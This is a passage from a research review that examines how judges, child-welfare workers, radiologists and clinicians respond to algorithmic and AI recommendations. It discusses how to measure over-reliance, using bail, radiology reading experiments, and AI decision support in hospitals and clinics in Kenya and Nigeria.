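Albright's evidence that recommendations do more than convey predictions is stronger than the evidence that they shield judges from blame. Kentucky's recommendation came from the legislature, so some judges may have followed it because they felt obliged to respect the law. Others may have followed it to avoid giving even a short reason for an override. Both explanations predict more lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants and no change for the rest.

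### Judges who override recommendations

Courts often know how many recommendations their judges override. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A points formula recommended release for about 84% of defendants and detention for the rest. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release, 54% of those to detain, and 18% of all recommendations.

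An override rate has the same fault as an agreement rate, since it is one minus the agreement rate. Suppose two judges each override 54% of detention recommendations. Without the score, the first would have released 80% of these defendants and the second 54%. The score turned about a third of the first judge's releases into detentions and none of the second's. Raji and Liu make the same point with a model in which a judge's responsiveness is only a lower limit on how often the judge agrees with the recommendation.

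In these data, an override may reflect whether the defendant could afford bail rather than what the judge chose. Angelova and colleagues count defendants as released if they paid bail and as detained if they could not. If a judge sets the same bail for two low-risk defendants and only one can afford it, the other's detention counts as an override.

The judges did respond to the score. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the threshold where the recommendation changed from release to detention. The displayed risk of a new arrest also rises there from 5 to 6, the top of its scale, so the fall measures the combined average influence of the number and the recommendation near the threshold.

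Angelova and colleagues mainly ask whether overrides improve on the formula. To get around the selective labels problem, they rely on judges' rotating shifts, which make it largely random which judge hears a case. If one judge released almost everyone, the misconduct rate among those defendants would be close to the rate for all defendants, including those whom stricter judges detain. No judge needs to be that lenient, because the researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate, fit a line and extend it to 100%. They repeat this for defendants below each score cutoff to estimate what would happen if the formula made the decisions.

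They then compare each judge with the formula at the same release rate, so that a lenient judge does not look worse for releasing more people. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again.

| Result | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who do worse than the formula alone | 90% | 6.1 points |
| Judges who do worse than releasing people at random | 69% | 14.1 points |
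| Average increase in misconduct compared with the formula | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |

The journal version by Angelova and colleagues has the same two main results. The comparison with random release is the less certain one. It depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if everyone were released, compared with 15.9% of those the judges released. That estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the 1.2-point gap is only slightly larger than the standard error.

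Judges can have a worse record than the formula even when most defendants they release against its advice cause no problems. The published shares imply that about 29% of defendants released against a detention recommendation committed misconduct, compared with about 14% of those released as recommended. The formula ranks defendants by risk better than judges do, but most people in even its high-risk group would return to court without a new arrest. A case-by-case measure of reliance on "wrong" risk scores will therefore count most recommendations to detain as wrong.

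Judges with better estimated performance in the first half of the period tended to do better in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance. Better and worse judges overrode the formula at similar rates, and experience, gender and political affiliation did not predict performance either. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but this was the only significant result among several characteristics tested and could easily have arisen by chance.

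The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a defendant from one of their earlier cases was arrested for a serious violent offence. The better judges seem to have made more use of relevant facts that the formula did not include. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

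All 62 judges saw the formula's score, so the study compares judges who have the score with the formula alone. A judge who does worse than the formula might do even worse without the score. The study therefore provides override rates and a good test of whether overrides help, but it does not estimate how often each judge would have decided differently without the score.

### Accidental errors in the displayed score

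Mistakes in calculating a score can produce advice that is wrong for reasons unrelated to the case, which the other designs lack. If a clerk adds up the points incorrectly, a judge can receive different recommendations for two similar defendants. Albright describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl that used such errors in sentencing guidelines and found that mistakenly high or low recommendations affected the sentences judges gave. This is direct field evidence that wrong advice influences decisions, though the advice came from a worksheet, not AI.

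The best-known example in child welfare involves a tool for hotline workers, who decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs investigation. A technical fault caused the tool to show some workers the wrong risk score. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used the fault to study "corrective overrides", in which a worker rejects a recommendation that was based on a wrong score. Workers' decisions came closer to the tool's assessments after the agency introduced it, but workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong.

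Lower adherence to faulty scores is encouraging, but it does not by itself show that workers noticed the faults. Workers who never look at the score will also match it less often when it is wrong, because a faulty score is less closely related to the facts of the call. The invented figures below show the share of calls that two groups of workers investigate.

| Score the tool should have shown | Score it showed | Workers who ignore the score | Workers who use the score |
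|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 70% | 80% |
| Low | High | 40% | 50% |
| Low | Low | 40% | 35% |

In both groups, workers follow a high score 30 percentage points less often when it is faulty. The groups differ only in the last two rows, which compare calls that should have had the same low score. The faulty high score has no effect on investigations in the first group and raises them by 15 points in the second. This increase is still not the over-reliance rate, because the comparison is with workers who saw a correct low score, not with unaided workers. If the second group would investigate 40% of these calls without a score, the faulty score added 10 points, and the other 5 are the reduction that a correct low score would have produced.

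The comparison is valid only if the fault is unrelated to anything else that affects the decision. If it occurred mainly for families with incomplete records, for example, workers might treat those calls differently whatever the screen showed. Researchers can check this by calculating what the tool would have shown on calls decided before it was introduced. The same calculation can be used to estimate unaided agreement, as long as calls and agency policy did not change in the meantime.

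A score counts as wrong here if it differs from the one the tool should have produced, which is a narrower meaning than in the rest of the literature. The intended score may itself be a poor guide to the child's safety, and the faulty one may happen to be better. The design can therefore show how workers respond to malfunctions, but errors the tool makes when working properly may be harder to spot because they are more likely to fit the facts on the worker's screen.

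A randomised trial in child protection, such as the one by Grimon and Mills, can measure the average influence of a tool without assuming that nothing else changed when it arrived. Separating the effects of correct and wrong advice would also require recording the score when workers don't see it, and a way to tell which children were in danger. Later injuries and reports only partly show this, because an investigation may prevent the harm that the score predicted, making a correct warning look like a false alarm.

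## Experiments with radiologists and other clinicians

Reading experiments avoid two problems that limit research in courts. Many doctors can read the same X-ray, with and without AI output, and an expert panel can supply a reference answer for every patient, whatever the participants decide.

### The Collab-CXR experiments

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes the Collab-CXR experiments, in which 227 radiologists assessed patients from a pool of 324 chest X-ray cases. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that gives a probability for each possible finding. One of the project's two registrations, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023), lists its trial as running from January to May 2022, so the results concern a much older system than those now on sale.

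Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history added, with the AI's probabilities added, and with both. The AI had no access to the history. For each finding, radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

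Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York supplied the reference answers, using the X-ray and history but no AI. A finding counts as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%.

| Design | Radiologists | Reading schedule | What the readings show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 cases once each, 15 per condition, conditions in random order | The average effect of the AI, since no radiologist reads a case both ways |
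| 2 | 33 | 60 cases four times each, once per condition, at least two weeks apart | Changes by the same person on the same case, including self-contradiction |
| 3 | 35 | 50 cases without the AI, then the same 50 with it | Changes by the same person on the same case, including any effect of a second look |

Design 1 is a split-case crossover, and Design 2 is a repeat-reading crossover. Design 3 resembles a two-stage design, except that radiologists finished all 50 cases before seeing the AI's output for any of them.

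### Whether the three designs agree

Agarwal and colleagues measure influence by how much closer radiologists' probabilities are to the AI's when the radiologists can see its output. They measure error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the reference answer, which is 100% if the finding is present and 0% if it is absent. The table gives both in percentage points, calculated from their regressions.

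| Comparison | Movement towards the AI | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 4.0 | +0.2 |
| Design 2, first to fourth session | 3.9, 3.3, 3.8, 3.0 | +0.9, −0.2, +0.5, +0.7 |
| Design 3 | 4.6 | +0.2 |
| First condition only, Designs 1 and 2 | 4.0 | +1.1 |

The designs gave very similar results. A joint test found no significant differences between them, or between the sessions of Design 2, in either movement (p = 0.61) or error (p = 0.92). When radiologists saw only the X-ray, their probabilities were on average 21 points away from the AI's, so seeing its output closed a little under a fifth of the gap.

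The last row uses only the first condition each radiologist read under, so it is an ordinary comparison of randomly assigned groups. It gives the same estimate of movement, but with a standard error of 1.3 points, compared with 0.3 for all the data. The error is larger partly because this row uses only an eighth of the assessments. The rest of the difference comes from comparing different radiologists with each other, which is why researchers who pay radiologists by the case prefer to have each one read under every condition.

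Design 2 can also test whether radiologists remembered the AI's output from an earlier session. If they did, their later unaided readings would be closer to it. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of this, so a gap of two weeks seems to have been long enough here.

The agreement is reassuring, but the designs used different participants, so it is not a pure test of the designs themselves. The radiologists in Design 2 were unpaid hospital staff in Vietnam who recommended follow-up for 40% of findings, compared with 27% in Design 1 and 23% in Design 3. The designs may also share a bias. Before the experiment, every participant looked at 50 example X-rays with the AI's output, and about 60% had already used AI tools for radiology, so even the first unaided readings did not come from people new to AI.

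### Accuracy and the choice of reference answer

With the X-ray alone, radiologists' average error was 22.6 points. Adding the AI's output changed the error by +0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to +1.1. Adding clinical history reduced it by 0.9 points, a small but statistically significant effect.

The lack of benefit is surprising because the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients with a finding above patients without it. But both results depend on the reference answer. The table shows the results for readings without clinical history when Agarwal and colleagues replace that answer.

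| Reference answer | Radiologists less accurate than the AI | Change in error with the AI (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts | 78% | +0.3 (0.4) |
| Five experts, finding present above 30% | 78% | −0.1 (0.4) |
| Five experts, clear cases only | 61% | +0.7 (0.4) |
| Other participants, reading with history | 43% | +0.8 (0.4) |
| Other participants, reading the X-ray alone | 48% | +1.9 (0.4) |

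Agarwal and colleagues describe the AI's advantage as stable across most of these choices, but it disappears when other participants supply the reference. Those participants read without AI, so the estimates in the last two rows are probably too pessimistic. Under this reference, a radiologist who rightly follows the AI against the majority of colleagues is marked wrong. The expert panel may have the same problem to a lesser degree, since it also read without AI and may share some of the participants' mistakes.

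### When the AI's output helped and when it did harm

The average combines effects in opposite directions. When the AI gave a probability close to zero, seeing it made radiologists more accurate. Seeing a probability in the middle of the scale made both their own probability estimates and their follow-up decisions worse. The AI gave very high probabilities in too few cases to say much about them.

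A likely reason for the harm is that uncertain AI outputs made radiologists more inclined to suspect a finding. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it reported higher probabilities than those who did not, although the experts judged only about 15% of the findings to be present. The AI's scale may have contributed, because its probabilities in Design 1 averaged 31%, about twice the share of findings that were present. Anyone who took them at face value would have overestimated how likely findings were.

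These results do not separate reliance on correct advice from reliance on incorrect advice. The AI gave probabilities, and an output of 40% is neither right nor wrong until someone chooses a cutoff. The data are public, so other researchers could treat probabilities above 50% as a "yes" and calculate how far radiologists' answers moved towards the AI's when it was correct and when it was incorrect.

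Agarwal and colleagues also sort cases by the radiologist's unaided probability. Seeing the AI's output helped when radiologists had been uncertain and did harm when they had been confident that a finding was absent. This evidence is weaker because the same unaided reading both sorts the cases and serves as the comparison. Regression to the mean could therefore produce the same pattern even if radiologists ignored the AI. Sorting by the AI's probability avoids this problem. In Design 2, researchers could also sort by one unaided reading and compare against the other, after adjusting for the difference in clinical history.

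### Underweighting the AI and counting shared evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues explain the results with a model of how radiologists combine the AI's evidence with their own:

log-odds with the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × own log-odds

For a perfectly rational radiologist, b and d both equal 1, and the AI's assessment counts only for what it adds to what the radiologist already knows. A radiologist with b below d gives the AI too little weight relative to their own view, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. A radiologist who treats the AI's assessment as independent of their own, although both are based on the same X-ray, counts some of the evidence twice.

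Only Designs 2 and 3 have the necessary pairs of readings. Agarwal and colleagues fitted three versions of the model, which differ in how much of the overlap radiologists take into account.

| Radiologists account for | b | d | Misfit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap with the AI | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Overlap on the same finding | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Overlap across all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

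The first version fits best. For example, suppose that 15% of patients have a finding, and that 35% of the patients who receive a certain AI output have it. On its own, the output raises the log-odds of the finding by 1.12. A radiologist who would have said 40% without it has log-odds of −0.41. The model predicts log-odds of 0.26 × 1.12 − 0.88 × 0.41, or about −0.07, which is a probability of 48%.

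But the radiologist has already noticed the shadow that the AI responded to. If the AI usually gives an even higher output for X-rays that look this suspicious, this output is mildly reassuring. The correct answer might then be 30%, which means the radiologist has moved in the wrong direction.

Underweighting alone could not produce this harm. A radiologist who moves too little, but in the right direction, changes a decision only when a fully rational radiologist would also change it. They lose some of the AI's benefit but never make a worse decision because of it. Ignoring the overlap can make a decision worse, which is why Agarwal and colleagues believe radiologists make both mistakes.

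The evidence for underweighting is weaker than the evidence for ignoring the overlap. When the researchers corrected radiologists' own probabilities for over- and underconfidence before estimating b and d, the estimates became 0.60 and 0.64, which means radiologists gave the AI's evidence almost the same weight as their own. The version that ignores the overlap still fitted better than the other two, although all three fitted much worse than they did without the correction.

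The form of the equation may also be wrong. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people in the United States to judge whether faces in photographs belonged to someone over 21, before and after an AI recommendation. People changed their probabilities most when the recommendation contradicted a confident first answer, and less when they had been unsure. An equation like the one above predicts larger changes for people who are unsure, and two other rules predicted the answers better than it did. These participants were not experts, they recorded a first answer every time, and the AI gave them a verdict instead of a probability, so the finding may not apply to radiologists. But it shows that a low b can partly reflect a poor choice of equation.

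Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output. For airspace opacity, when missing a finding is very harmful, the best policy they found involves a radiologist in 51% of cases, usually without the AI. This conclusion comes from the measured errors and does not depend on the equation. But the researchers acknowledge that radiologists may read a case differently if they know the AI has passed it to them.

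Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, treat the display as a design choice, because people respond differently to the same prediction when a system hides it, shows it or adds a warning. A measurement of reliance is therefore specific to the display used for the aided decision D(1). A switch rate measured when the AI shows probabilities on a screen may not hold when the same AI marks regions of the image.

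CheXpert showed no benefit, but radiologists in the 2026 brain MRI study described earlier were much more accurate with a newer system, a language model, than they were alone.

### Differences between radiologists

In Collab-CXR, 48% of the radiologists did better on average with the AI. That alone isn't evidence that the AI helps some people and not others, because about half would do better by chance if it made no difference to anyone.

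In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for traits that predict which radiologists benefit from AI assistance. They analysed 15 findings using data from 140 of the radiologists, of whom 107 read each case once and 33 read cases repeatedly. Agarwal and colleagues report that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted how much a radiologist gained.

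Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed all 227 radiologists and added a second trait, calibration, or how closely a person's average confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who is 90% confident on average and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Martin measured both traits on cases other than the one being compared, because otherwise an unusually bad unaided reading could make a radiologist look both weak and greatly helped by the AI.

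Across the 15 findings, accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. The table shows how many percentage points the gain from the AI changes when one trait rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same.

| Radiologists | Higher unaided accuracy | Better calibration |
|---|---|---|
| All 227 | −0.69 (p = 0.005) | +0.49 (p = 0.03) |
| Design 1 | −0.75 (p = 0.06) | +0.48 (p = 0.17) |
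| Design 2 | −0.41 (p = 0.004) | +0.15 (p = 0.30) |
| Design 3 | −0.70 (p = 0.05) | +0.81 (p = 0.009) |
| 140 selected to resemble Yu and colleagues' sample | −0.43 (p = 0.20) | +0.34 (p = 0.25) |

Less accurate radiologists gained more, as did those with a better sense of their own accuracy. The first result is plausible because less accurate radiologists had more errors to correct, and its direction is the same in every row. The second is tentative because the association is strongest in Design 3, where the AI's output always came with a second look at the X-ray, and weakest in Design 2, where the comparison is cleaner. It was also not statistically significant with two other measures of calibration.

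Martin also found that Yu and colleagues' analysis code excluded people who saw the AI's output sequentially instead of together with the case. The public files do not show who these people were. Yu and colleagues included 107 single-reading radiologists, 52 fewer than the 159 in Design 1, so up to a third of Design 1 may have used the sequential format. If people using that format gave an answer before seeing the AI's output, Design 1 combines procedures with and without a first answer, which researchers most need to keep apart.

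Neither analysis shows who is better at resisting wrong advice, because a gain in accuracy combines corrected and induced errors.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

The AI in Collab-CXR made its own errors, but in other experiments researchers choose in advance which advice will be wrong. The best-known experiment of this kind, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), used simulated suggestions that radiologists believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

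| Experience | Right with correct advice | Right with wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

These falls are often taken as the harm done by wrong advice. But as *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes clear, the figures of about 80% are for readers with correct advice, not readers working alone. The difference therefore adds together two effects:

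Difference = gain from correct advice + loss from wrong advice

If inexperienced readers would have been right 50% of the time alone, correct advice raised their accuracy by about 30 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 30. If they would have been right 75% of the time, nearly all of the difference between the two conditions came from wrong advice lowering their accuracy. We cannot tell which baseline is closer to the truth without unaided readings of the same mammograms. The experiment is still strong evidence that the suggestions influenced ratings, because a fall this large is hard to explain if readers ignored them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes the underlying images as identical, which would rule out harder mammograms as the cause.

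The effect of experience is also uncertain. If inexperienced readers would be right 50% of the time alone and very experienced readers 70%, wrong advice would lower accuracy by 30 points in the first group and 25 in the second. These drops are much closer to each other than the total differences between accuracy with correct and wrong advice, which are 60 and 37 points. Inexperienced readers may have a larger total difference mainly because correct advice helps them more.

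The aneurysm experiment by Kim and colleagues, described earlier, included unaided readings. The AI's false findings misled mainly the least experienced readers, which supports the idea that experience protects against wrong advice, but each experience group had only three people.

A 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave radiology residents wrong interpretations of breast images along with a numerical risk. It counted automation bias whenever a resident's BI-RADS category or recommended treatment matched the wrong suggestion. This traditional measure of over-reliance also counts residents as biased if they would have made the same mistake alone. Accepting a match on either the category or the treatment adds to the overcount. If residents working alone would choose the suggested wrong category in 15% of cases and the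 suggested wrong treatment in another 10%, the study would record a bias of 25% even if nobody read the suggestions.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites similar findings from other specialties. Clinicians looking at chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. An AI assistant for pathologists improved their overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. A comparison with unaided pathologists matters most on these cases, because they are where pathologists are most likely to make the AI's mistake on their own. The review found no experiment in which sonographers, who interpret ultrasound images as they make them, received deliberately wrong advice during a live scan.

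### How reading experiments differ from practice

**Disease frequency.** Studies often include a much higher share of sick patients than a clinic would see, because otherwise they would need thousands of readings to cover a few cancers. This changes how often the AI's flags are wrong. Suppose an AI flags 90% of patients with cancer and 10% of healthy patients. If half of 1,000 patients have cancer, it produces 450 correct flags and 50 false ones. If only five have cancer, as there might be in screening, it produces four or five correct flags and about 100 false ones. A radiologist who learns to trust flags in the first setting may be much more sceptical in the second, so the switch rate for false flags could be lower in practice, though radiologists would also face far more of them.

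Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, designed a study to examine the effects of both the experimental setting and the AI. They selected mammograms from screening between 2010 and 2013, half of them from women with cancer, for which they already had the original radiologists' decisions. Breast radiologists read the set without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. Comparing the original decisions with the new unaided ones shows the effect of moving from screening to an experiment where half the women have cancer. Comparing the two new readings shows the effect of the AI, although practice could account for part of any change because every radiologist read with AI second.

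**Incentives.** In Designs 1 and 3 of Collab-CXR, a random group of radiologists could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy. When the X-ray was the only other information, seeing the AI's output moved their probabilities 5.4 points towards it, compared with 3.3 points for radiologists without the bonus. A joint test of all the differences between the groups was not significant (p = 0.17), and the bonus did not measurably change accuracy. This is weak evidence that people use advice more when they have a reason to be right. Doctors also want to avoid harming patients and being sued, and a bonus does not reproduce those motives.

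Participants had no time limit and took 2.8 minutes per patient on average. The AI slowed them by about 4%. In Design 2, radiologists spent about 80 seconds less on each patient in the fourth session than in the first, but moved towards the AI by similar amounts in both, so familiarity with the task did not make them depend on the AI much more. Radiologists who hurry because patients are waiting may behave differently from those who have become quicker with practice.

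Participants knew the cases were old and their answers could not affect a patient. To check whether this made them careless, Agarwal and colleagues compared them with the Stanford radiologists who first read the same X-rays. On the two main findings, both groups disagreed with the expert panel about 19% of the time. Across all the findings with AI predictions, the comparison depends on how the researchers classify uncertain wording in the original reports. If they count it as negative, participants made errors in 8.6% of assessments and the original radiologists in 6.5%.

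This is good evidence that participants made a normal effort when reading alone. It does not show that they used the AI as they would at work, because the comparison with the original radiologists covers only readings without AI. Participants also received an explanation of how the AI performed, took a test on the instructions and gave a probability for every main finding, while radiologists at work usually write a report in their own words.

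## Clinical AI in routine use

Hospitals that use AI every day record far more decisions than any reading experiment, but most keep only the AI's output and the doctor's final diagnosis. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) used such records to study the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, at eight sites of an academic health system. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists from 2012 to 2024, and the sites introduced the AI between August 2019 and July 2022. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays an orange alert with an image of the suspicious region.

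### What the agreement rates show

The average radiologist agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. This gap mostly reflects how rare clots are, although Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative findings more readily.

| AI's finding | Radiologist's diagnosis | Share of scans |
|---|---|---|
| Clot | Clot | 8.9% |
| Clot | No clot | 1.7% |
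| No clot | Clot | 1.6% |
| No clot | No clot | 87.8% |

The two kinds of disagreement are almost equally common, but their percentages are very different because the AI found a clot in only about one scan in ten. Any two readers who disagreed equally often in each direction would show a similar gap.

Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.11% of scans before the AI was introduced and 10.25% afterwards. The AI may have changed few diagnoses, or many in opposite directions. The mix of patients also changed, as the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%.

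Some radiologists rejected about half of the AI's positive findings and others almost none, but small samples exaggerate these differences. The least busy quarter of radiologists read a median of seven scans, which would typically include about one positive finding, so many of their rejection rates must be 0% or 100%. Female radiologists accepted 88% of positive findings and male radiologists 82%. These rates measure agreement with the AI, and they could differ because women diagnose more clots on such scans even without it.

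### Why radiologists rejected fewer positive findings

Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly stabilised. Let u be the share of positive findings that radiologists would reject if they read alone, and s the switch rate. Under the one-direction assumption:

Rejection rate = u × (1 − s)

The invented figures below show two ways to get the same fall.

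| | Would reject alone (u) | Switch rate (s) | Reject with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Later, if radiologists rely on the AI more | 40% | 70% | 12% |
| Later, if they would agree with it more anyway | 16% | 25% | 12% |

Radiologists might rely on the AI more because they have stopped checking its findings, have seen that the findings are usually right, or fear liability for missing a clot. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention all three explanations and say the fall could reflect either learning or automation bias. If radiologists had learned when the AI is right, the switch rate would rise mainly for correct findings. Testing this requires the correct answers as well as an unaided baseline.

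Radiologists might also agree with the AI more without relying on it more. If the model improved, it would make fewer false findings for them to reject. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues write that the interface improved while the core functionality stayed consistent, which makes a better model less likely but does not rule out updates. Updates can matter a good deal. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that a newer version of one mammography system gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for an older version. Radiologists may also have learned from using the AI to spot clots they would once have missed.

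Changes in the cases could also explain part of the fall. Four sites joined after the first year, and the pandemic reduced the number of scans in early 2020. The shift towards emergency patients explains very little, because radiologists rejected positive findings at similar rates for emergency patients (16%) and others (17%), and the rate also fell among emergency scans alone.

The diagnosis rate offers a rough test of whether radiologists came to rely more on the AI. If the AI flagged 10.7% of scans every year and radiologists went from accepting 70% of those findings to accepting 88%, the share of scans with a diagnosed clot would rise by 1.9 percentage points. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no discernible change in that share. If the AI instead made fewer false findings, acceptance could have risen by the same amount with a flat diagnosis rate, while the share of scans flagged fell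 from about 12.7% to 10.1%. The flat rate is therefore weak evidence that greater reliance is not the only explanation, although a change in patients could have hidden an increase. Comparing the share of scans the AI flagged each year would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Follow-up scans and other sources of correct answers

A second scan soon after the first gives a partial check on whether the clinician or the AI was right. Of the 35,896 patients whose first scan had AI output, 1,375 (3.8%) returned within 30 days according to the paper's main text, but a figure note gives the number as 4,095.

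| First scan | Second scan: both find no clot | Second scan: both find a clot | Second scan: same disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 54% | 15% | 31% |
| Only the AI found a clot | 65% | 31% | 0% |

The 54% suggests that many radiologists who overrode a negative finding were mistaken, but the evidence is weak. The percentages imply only 48 patients in the first row and 26 in the second, so the 95% confidence interval for the 54% is about 40% to 67%. Treatment may also have cleared a real clot before the second scan. Even when the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36% of follow-up scans. In the second row, the 31% may be clots that the radiologist missed or new clots that formed after the first scan. The second reading is also not independent, because radiologists again saw the AI's output and could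 usually consult the earlier report.

Patients who return also differ from those who don't. About 9% came back after only the radiologist had found a clot, compared with 3.5% after neither the radiologist nor the AI had found one. Suppose radiologists reject 600 of the AI's positive findings and are wrong about 100 of them. If 20% of the patients with missed clots return because they still feel ill, and 4% of the others return, the follow-up group contains 20 patients with missed clots and 20 without. Radiologists were wrong about half of the patients in that group, but only 17% of all 600.

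Treating the signed report as the correct answer would be worse, because every positive finding that a radiologist accepted would count as correct. The AI's positive findings would appear to have improved from 70% to 88% correct, even if radiologists had just stopped checking them.

In cancer screening, doctors usually order further tests only when someone suspects cancer, so a cancer that both the radiologist and the AI miss stays hidden at first. Some of these missed cancers are found before the next screening, but not every cancer found in that interval was missed earlier. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms from 119 cases found between screenings. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 37 (31%), so counting all 119 as missed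 would overstate the number of errors about threefold.

A better approach is to seek an answer for every patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues did this at two clinics in Nigeria (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). Health workers wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients and could revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not the physician had ordered them.

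Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the laboratory results were mixed. One likely reason is that the feedback improved how the plans were written more than the decisions in them. Health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and did only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought the plan closer to the physician's. If the study had relied only on the academic reviewers, the health workers would have seemed much better at using the advice.

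### Silent recording and staggered introduction

The pulmonary embolism data contain AI output only from after each site's launch, so nobody knows how often unaided radiologists would have agreed with it. To estimate this baseline, researchers could run the current software on archived scans from before the launch and count how often radiologists had diagnosed a clot where the AI now finds one. They would need to use the same version for both periods and exclude any scans the developer had used for training. A hospital that has not yet launched its AI can first run it for a few months without showing radiologists its output.

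Comparing the periods before and after launch still assumes that nothing else changed. A staggered introduction relaxes this assumption, because hospitals that don't yet display the AI's findings provide an estimate of what would have happened anyway. Suppose clinicians' agreement with the AI's positive findings rises from 65% to 85% at a hospital that starts displaying them, and from 65% to 70% at one that still records them without showing them to clinicians. Displaying the findings accounts for 15 of the 20 points, provided that the two hospitals would otherwise have changed in the same way.

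Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered rollout and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists to estimate the AI's effects on diagnosis and health. The rollout is not ideal for this because the three largest sites, with 75% of the scans, launched the AI within two weeks of one another, which leaves only smaller sites for comparison. Radiologists also worked at two sites on average, so some may have used the AI at one site and then read scans without it at another.

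### Randomised display in Kenyan clinics

Randomly choosing which clinicians see the AI's output avoids having to compare different periods or hospitals. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that did this in 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, with almost 40,000 visits. An AI tool using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, checked clinicians' notes during visits and displayed a red alert if it detected a serious problem. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. For the others, the tool ran in "shadow mode", storing its alerts without displaying them.

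| Visits with a red alert, late in the study | Without access | With access |
|---|---|---|
| At the first check of any part of the visit | 45% to 50% | 35% |
| At the last check of any part of the visit | 40% | 20% |

If a visit that ends without a red alert counts as agreement, the tool raised agreement from 60% to 80%. Under the one-direction assumption, the switch rate is 20 ÷ 40, or 50%. Using only clinicians with access would give a different answer, because their alerts fell by 15 points during the visit. Some of those alerts would have disappeared anyway as clinicians completed their notes. Part of the tool's effect was also already present at the first check, apparently because clinicians had learned to avoid common problems.

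The 20-point difference between the groups includes more than the effect of the alerts. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert. The difference appeared after Penda made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The alerts also depend on what clinicians type, so some may have learned to write notes that avoid a red alert without changing the patient's care.

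Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits. During the main study period, diagnostic errors were about 5.5 percentage points less common with the tool (a relative reduction of 16%, 95% confidence interval 7% to 24%), and treatment errors were about 7 points less common (a relative reduction of 13%, interval 7% to 18%). The ratings have the same weakness as the academic reviews in Nigeria, because the tool could improve the notes without improving the care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

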